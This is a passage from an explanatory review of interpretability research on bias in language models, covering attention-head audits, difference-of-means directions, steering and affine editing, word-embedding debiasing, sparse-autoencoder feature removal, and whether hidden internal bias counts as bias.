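Across all four prompts, the score still correlated with length at −0.76. But the relationship was inconsistent within each prompt, and among the one-sentence answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the score. The overall correlation came from differences between the prompts. If every answer to one prompt is short and scores 5, and every answer to another is long and scores 2, length and score are perfectly correlated overall, even though length makes no difference within either prompt.

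The prompt given to Qwen explained 64% of the variation in the score, while answer length and the fairness label together explained 52%. The one-sentence prompt (answers of about 10 tokens) and the reasoning prompt (about 384) both raised the score, while the prompt for a detailed explanation (about 165) lowered it, so the prompt's effect did not consistently rise or fall with answer length.

Ruling out length does not show that the heads carry bias, despite the last column of the table. In 59 of the 60 one-sentence answers, the fairness label matched whether the answer named one of the groups. The match is partly true by definition, since an answer has to name a group to count as unfair. A head that only helps the model write the word "men" could therefore get the same score as one that carries a stereotype about men. Bias benchmarks have the same problem of construct validity, and more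 data of the same kind would not solve it.

Next, Alam switched attention heads off and asked each model 80 new questions. The original description leaves the reference direction unclear, so Alam tried two versions of the direction and got mostly different heads with each.

| Heads switched off | Unfair answers, Qwen | Unfair answers, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 70.8% |
| Selected heads, reference from the final layer | 77.5% | 58.2% (31% of answers unusable) |
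| Selected heads, reference from the head's own layer | 87.3% | 79.5% |
| Random heads from the same layers, range | 64.1–100% | 60.3–88.6% |

The only apparent improvement was in Llama, where 31% of the answers could not be classified, so Alam excluded it. None of the other selections reduced unfair answers. Prompt wording had a far larger effect. In a separate test on Qwen, removing the assigned role from the prompt cut unfair answers from 97% to 18%.

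To check whether 80 questions were enough to detect an improvement, Alam used a control set of heads that ranked high for fair answers but not for unfair ones. Switching these off turned 8 of Qwen's 19 fair answers into unfair ones, and 13 of Llama's, with no changes in the other direction (p = 0.00003 for the two models together), so the experiment could detect an effect of this size. Alam suggests that the score contains information about refusing to answer, not about stereotypes.

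The control result for Qwen is less clear than the p-value suggests. Switching off some random sets of heads eliminated even more of Qwen's fair answers than switching off the selected heads, and with the other reference direction, the control set and the selected heads had almost the same effect. The experiment shows that switching off ten heads can change the result, but it is only weak evidence that the method can identify the heads that matter for refusing.

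The audit has other limits, most of which Alam acknowledges. It covers two models of similar size, both stored at reduced precision (4 bits per weight), which may affect the scores of individual heads. It used 60 questions to identify the heads, while Han and colleagues used 2,516, so it could have missed a real effect. Simple rules labelled the answers and agreed with a human reader 87% of the time, but that reader was Alam. The four prompts differed in both wording and format, so the 64% can't be attributed to one feature of the prompt. Alam claims only that this procedure fails to show that attention heads carry bias, not that they carry none.

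### What a localisation claim needs

A convincing claim has to rule out at least one other thing the score might measure, such as length, grammar or the mention of a group. Correlations aren't enough for this, as Alam's experience shows. Before running the four-prompt experiment, Alam predicted that the heads would follow length and not the fairness label, but was wrong about the label. An experiment has to include cases where the two explanations predict different results. For the nurse prompt, researchers could check whether patching a head changes the pronoun for "nurse" without changing the pronouns for "actress" and "man".

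It also needs several sets of random controls that match the selected components in number and layer. In Alam's tests on Qwen, the share of unfair answers ranged from 64% to 100% depending on which ten heads were switched off. A researcher who used only the set at 100% for comparison could present almost any selection as an improvement. Lin and colleagues' 50 random trials are better because they show where the chosen neurons fall in the whole range.

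Finally, researchers have to check that the model still works, preferably on the same questions they use to measure bias. Lin and colleagues point out that a model that has lost all its ability answers randomly about every group, so it appears almost unbiased. Alam cites a study by Dasu and colleagues in which random pruning gave the best bias score in one comparison but raised perplexity to about a million times its normal level.

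The way researchers count meaningless answers can hide this problem. Suppose a model gives 80 unfair and 20 fair answers, and after an intervention it gives 56 unfair, 14 fair and 30 meaningless ones. Of the 70 other answers, 80% are still unfair. If researchers count the meaningless answers as "not unfair", the rate falls to 56% and the intervention looks successful. Leaving them out can also mislead, because the answers that became meaningless may be mostly ones that would have been unfair. Alam therefore discards any test in which more than 20% of the answers are unusable.

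## Finding bias in a model's internal representations

A model may represent a concept across many attention heads and neurons rather than a few. If the concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors, researchers can measure it without knowing which components produced it. They can also move an activation along that direction and see whether the output changes.

### Directions, steering and removal

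The simplest way to find a direction is to run a model on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as the same CVs with women's names and with men's names. The researcher averages the activations for each set at one layer and subtracts one average from the other. Because the CVs are otherwise identical, the effects of experience and education cancel out, and the result mainly reflects the change of name.

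Real activation vectors have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average activation vector is (5, 5) for women's names and (2, 1) for men's names. The difference of means, *d*, is (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing *d* by 5 gives a vector of length 1, u = (0.6, 0.8).

The projection of an activation *v* onto *u*, written v · u, measures how far *v* lies along the direction. The women's average has a projection of 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7, and the men's has a projection of 2. A new CV with the activation (6, 3) has a projection of 6, so it is closer to the women's average. A researcher can edit that activation in several ways:

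| Edit | Formula | (6, 3) becomes | New projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | v + αd, here with α = 1 | (9, 7) | 11 |
| Removal | v − (v · u)u | (2.4, −1.8) | 0 |
| Affine editing | v − (v · u − b)u, here with b = 4.5 | (5.1, 1.8) | 4.5 |

All three leave the part of the activation at right angles to *u* unchanged. Removal sets the value along *u* to zero, which is not neutral here because zero lies beyond the men's average of 2, on the side away from the women's average. Affine editing instead moves every activation to a chosen value *b* along *u*, usually the midpoint between the two averages.

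Steering tests whether a difference in projection can affect the output. However, a large α can push an activation far beyond its normal range. If the output changes at a projection of 11, that does not show that the ordinary difference between 2 and 7 affects it.

Researchers also have to check what a direction represents. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) looked for race directions in three models as they processed hospital notes. Some notes stated a patient's race, while others mentioned only a language or a country. For white patients, the directions learned from these indirect mentions corresponded to words such as "Russian" and "Moscow", so a direction labelled "white" might represent something much narrower. Reversing the neurons most closely aligned with race changed some biased predictions but left much of the bias, which suggests that the bias was spread more widely.

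### Removing gender from word vectors

The best-known early attempt to remove a bias direction is *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016). It studied word embeddings that were trained on Google News articles and represented each word as a vector of 300 numbers. Arithmetic on such vectors can solve analogies. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The same arithmetic produced the analogy in the paper's title.

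The researchers generated 150 analogies for "she" and "he" and showed each one to ten American crowd workers. At least half the workers who saw an analogy judged it appropriate in 72 cases, such as queen and king, and stereotyped in 29, such as nurse and surgeon.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction by taking the difference between the two words in each of ten pairs, including "she" and "he", and calculating the single direction that best summarised these differences. They removed this direction from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", but not from words such as "queen". They then adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally close to both.

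They also described indirect bias, which appears between two gender-neutral words. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and the gender direction accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". After they removed the gender direction, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations most associated with softball, but "bookkeeper" still was.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that much more of the gender information remained. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations before the removal, excluding words that are gendered by definition, and used an algorithm to sort their edited vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the unedited vectors. A classifier trained on another sample of edited vectors was 88.9% accurate at predicting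 the original associations of words it had not seen, compared with 98.3% for unedited vectors.

After the gender direction was removed, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he". But the distances between most words had barely changed, so "nurse" was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's association with gender but does not determine that association.

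The algorithm may have partly separated the words by subject matter rather than gender. The most female-associated words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-associated ones included "rookie" and "training camp", so separating clothing and family from sport would have scored well. This objection applies less to the result for professions, where the correlation between a profession's original bias and the number of male-associated words near it fell only from 0.75 to 0.61 after debiasing.

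### Editing race and gender directions in hiring

Gonen and Goldberg tested whether gender information remained after an edit, but a developer of hiring software may care more about whether the edit makes decisions fairer. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, using 111 real CVs from information technology. They changed the names to suggest a black or white man or woman and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against bias, and in this simple setting the warnings seemed to work. The racial gap in interview rates was no more than about 2% in the four open models (Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B and 27B, and Mistral Small 24B).

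Karvonen and Marks then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12% appeared despite the warnings. With details about Meta, Mistral's racial gap rose from 2% to 11%, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6% to 9% when they answered only yes or no.

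Asking these commercial models to reason first eliminated the gap, but it returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10% of candidates. That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description caused the gaps, but they were about as large without it.

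The researchers next used affine editing on the open models, since editing requires access to activations. They calculated race and gender directions from a separate set of invented decisions, not from the CVs. They divided each number in the difference of means by its standard deviation so that highly variable activations would not dominate. They then moved every activation to the midpoint at every layer and token. The gaps fell below 1% in most cases and below 2.5% in all.

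The edit also worked when the CVs had no names but mentioned an alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. These colleges differ in more than their racial makeup, but the edit greatly reduced the gap using a race direction calculated from other data, so race is a likely explanation. Deleting names alone would not have removed this bias.

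The cost to general ability varied. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects:

| Model | MMLU before editing | MMLU after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

Removing the directions entirely left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, so Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint. In settings that had shown no bias, editing changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8%, so the models were still selecting candidates rather than treating the groups equally by accepting or rejecting everyone.

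This result is the best evidence so far that editing a direction can make a realistic decision fairer, but it covers only two racial groups, two genders and one kind of decision. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan, who roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models but found that their edit worked poorly with other prompt templates. Gonen and Goldberg's finding may also apply, because information about race could remain elsewhere in the activations. Karvonen and Marks aimed only to stop that information from influencing decisions.

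### Adding race information instead of removing it

In one experiment, strengthening a model's representation of race reduced the measured bias. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 models to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". A model with no preference would make the stereotyped pairing half the time. The 70-billion-parameter base model did so 64% of the time, and the post-trained version 91%. Yet post-training reduced the model's agreement with explicit statements of the same stereotypes from 50% to 8%.

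To find out why, Sun and colleagues took the activations for "black" and "white" from an 8-billion-parameter model and inserted them into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The base model's activations favoured neither answer much, while the post-trained model's favoured colour. The researchers then replaced the post-trained model's activations for the two words with those from the phrase "Race: black and white". Stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and the replacement worked best in the early layers. Sun and colleagues suggest that safety training takes effect only when the model represents the words as being about race.

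The pairings may instead reflect negative meanings of the colour word that have little to do with people, as with the word lists given to GPT-4. Two other results from the larger model fit this explanation. When the prompt stated that the words were colours, the rate was 94%, about the same as before. When the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the rate was only 38.5%. The experiment shows that representing race can change a model's answers, but the original answers are weak evidence of bias against black people.

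### A model's estimate of a user's expertise

A direction can also represent a judgement about a person, such as how competent they are. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) define bias as the influence of a causally irrelevant attribute on a model's internal assessment of someone's abilities. An attribute is causally irrelevant if it should not change a rational assessor's estimate of expertise once profession and education are held constant. They count gender, race and socioeconomic status as irrelevant, and profession, education and being an adult or a child as relevant. By this definition, a model can be biased internally, in its outputs, or both.

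Researchers found an expertise direction by subtracting the model's average activation for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" from its average for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years." A user's expertise score is the projection of the activation at the prompt's last token onto this direction.

Fuentes and Mueller tested Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3 8B on 2,000 questions from 20 professions. After each question, the user mentioned a characteristic, as in "For reference, I'm a woman", and sometimes an occupation. The researchers measured the reading level of the outputs with two standard formulas based on sentence length, word length and the share of uncommon words. They expected a model to write more complex answers for users it represents as experts.

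Steering supported this. Moving activations towards expertise raised the reading level of the answers, and moving them the other way lowered it. The researchers also steered the models while they decided whether to hire candidates for an information technology job, using 111 CVs:

| Model | Hired, steered towards expertise | Hired, no steering | Hired, steered away from expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
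| Gemma-2 2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

The expertise direction can clearly affect hiring decisions, although steering Gemma-2 9B towards expertise made no difference. It does not explain Llama's ordinary decisions well, because the candidates Llama rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it hired.

The evidence for hidden bias by race and gender is much weaker than the steering results. In the main text, Fuentes and Mueller report that demographic details alone significantly change the expertise score, but according to the caption of the figure with these results, the differences by gender and race were not significant. For the hiring task, they describe internal differences between groups in the main text, but in an appendix they report no significant difference in hiring rates or expertise scores.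 In Gemma-2 9B, for example, the average score was between 67.0 and 67.3 for black and white men and women, and the hiring rate was between 77% and 80%.

Fuentes and Mueller do report significant differences within particular occupations, which an overall average could hide. Their hiring test may also have missed small effects, because with 111 CVs per group, the margin of error on a hiring rate was up to 9 percentage points. Comparing decisions on the same CV under different names would have been more sensitive.

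The clearest difference on an irrelevant attribute was by income. Users who said they had a high income generally got more complex answers than users who said they had a low income, though a simpler answer is not always worse. This bias was visible in the outputs, so it is not an example of hidden bias. The expertise score may not explain it in every model, since low-income users had high scores in Gemma-2 9B.

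### Sparse autoencoders

To calculate a difference of means, a researcher has to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large set of directions, called features, from a model's activations without being told what to look for. Given an activation *x*, it assigns each feature a strength *fᵢ* of zero or more and rebuilds the activation by adding up the feature directions *dᵢ*:

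x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ.

In a common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises high total feature strength, which encourages the network to use few features at a time. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The first two directions can rebuild it with strengths of 3 and 4, a total of 7. The third can rebuild it alone with a strength of 5, so the penalty favours that solution. Researchers then work out what each feature represents from the text that activates it. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) gives the Golden Gate Bridge feature as an example. Researchers remove a feature by setting its strength to zero.

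*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to test whether stereotypes can be removed from Gemma-2 9B without making it worse at recognising demographic groups. In one task, the model labelled 400 names by race or gender, which is legitimate recognition. In another, it assigned a race or gender to each of 41 professions, which invites stereotypes. In a third, it gave the level of education each profession requires.

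For professions, they measured bias as the distance between the model's answers, *P*, and a reference distribution, *R*:

KL = Σ P(c) log[P(c)/R(c)],

added up over the possible labels *c*. For race and gender, *R* is an equal split. If the model calls nurses female every time, the score with base-2 logarithms is 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1, and if it does so half the time, the score is 0. For education, *R* comes from American labour statistics.

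Shan and Mueller chose 100 features per layer in different ways. Attribution selects features by their effect on the answer, estimated with integrated gradients. Correlation selects features that tend to be active when a particular group is involved. A third method keeps only features that appear on both lists.

| Features removed | Accuracy on names | Bias on professions | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
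| Race, attribution | 94.9% → 92.9% | 0.910 → 0.599 | −34% |
| Race, correlation | 94.9% → 95.2% | 0.910 → 1.125 | +24% |
| Race, on both lists | 94.9% → 95.1% | 0.910 → 1.784 | +96% |
| Gender, attribution | 87.3% → 88.0% | 0.686 → 0.644 | −6% |
| Education, attribution | not applicable | 1.692 → 2.969 | +75% |
| Education, correlation | not applicable | 1.692 → 1.172 | −31% |

The first row is the main success, since racial stereotyping fell by a third and the model still recognised most names. The gender result is less impressive than it looks, because falls in the bias scores for cook, chief executive and supervisor account for nearly all of the average improvement. Scores for most professions did not change.

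Removing the attribution features made bias much worse for education. The model then tended to answer "bachelor's degree" whatever the profession. It had previously assigned teachers a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's 25% of the time, but now it always chose a bachelor's. Even the successful edit for race increased bias for some jobs, including janitor and carpenter. When Shan and Mueller put the label before the profession instead of after it, every removal method increased racial bias.

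Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition use separate mechanisms, and that each kind of bias needs its own remedy. The separation is plausible for race in the first format, but results from the reversed format show that it doesn't hold for the task in general. The features that mattered most had no obvious connection with race or gender, and were active on dates, numbers, computer code and technical language. Shan and Mueller suggest that these features stand in for competence, which the model associates with some groups more than others. The features may instead help the model write a formatted list. Removing attribution features did make the output less fluent, raising its perplexity by 30% on average, although the successful edit for race raised it by only 3%.

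A separate test used sentences in which a pronoun goes against the stereotype for an occupation. Accuracy on the hardest sentences rose from 69.6% to 79.6% after the researchers removed gender features chosen by attribution. But the other selection methods raised it to between 78% and 79%, so the result gives little reason to prefer one method. In earlier work, researchers removed gender features from a classifier that identifies people's professions. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that this test was too easy, because features for particular words would have been enough to pass it.

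### Whether hidden bias counts as bias

It is debatable whether a model is biased if an association inside it never affects its outputs. The clearest test case is *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), which tested Gemma-3 12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of black or white Americans. The model approved 27.13% of applications with black names and 27.27% of those with white names, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83). It was also about equally confident in its decisions on both groups.

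Inside the network, the average difference between the two versions grew from layer to layer and then almost vanished in the last one. Tripathy and Buckmann took 32 approved applications with white names and steered their internal representations towards the average for black names. In some middle layers, the strongest steering turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Steering approved applications with black names towards the average for white names had little effect, so the strength of the steering alone did not explain the denials. In Qwen2.5 14B, by contrast, decisions on applications with black names were easier to flip.

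As a check, the researchers repeated the experiment with differences between names from the same racial group, which flipped far fewer decisions. This supports the view that race mattered. But the same-group differences were also much smaller, and the method multiplies the difference by a fixed number. The intervention was therefore weaker, which could also explain why fewer decisions flipped.

One argument for calling this bias is that a model whose outputs are fair on one set of prompts may produce unfair outputs on another. Karvonen and Marks's models also looked fair until the prompts became more realistic. Suppose one name adds 2 points to a model's internal score for the same CV. If the model accepts every CV above 50, and none scores between 48 and 50 without the extra points, the name never changes a decision. If the employer then asks for only the best candidates, the cut-off rises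 to 80, and 6 of 100 CVs score between 78 and 80 without the extra points, the same 2 points raise the acceptance rate by 6 percentage points. On Fuentes and Mueller's definition, the model was biased in both cases because an irrelevant attribute changed its assessment of the candidate.

One objection to treating such representations as bias is that a model can represent a group without treating it unfairly. Shan and Mueller attribute bias to mechanisms specific to each task, not to the recognition of demographic groups, although their evidence depended on the format of the prompt. Steering does not refute this objection. The strongest steering in the mortgage experiment multiplied the average difference between black and white names by 40. That difference was about 1% of the size of a typical activation, so the steering added about 40% of that size, far more than changing a name would. The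 experiment shows that the model could use the information to deny mortgages, but not that it does so without steering.

Both sides have a point, because "an association inside the model" can mean different things. Activations that only reveal an applicant's race are not representational bias, but an internal score that differs between equally qualified people is, even if no decision changes. The mortgage study shows that activations differ with the race a name suggests and that this difference can affect decisions under strong steering, but not that the model ordinarily rates black applicants as less creditworthy.

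Researchers can investigate separately, without strong steering, whether a hidden difference is a practical risk. They can look at the model's confidence as well as its decisions, since a small shift in confidence could produce a gap in decisions if the cut-off changed. Tripathy and Buckmann found no such shift, so changing the cut-off alone would probably not have produced a gap in their test. Researchers can also vary the prompt in realistic ways, as Karvonen and Marks did, and see whether a gap appears.
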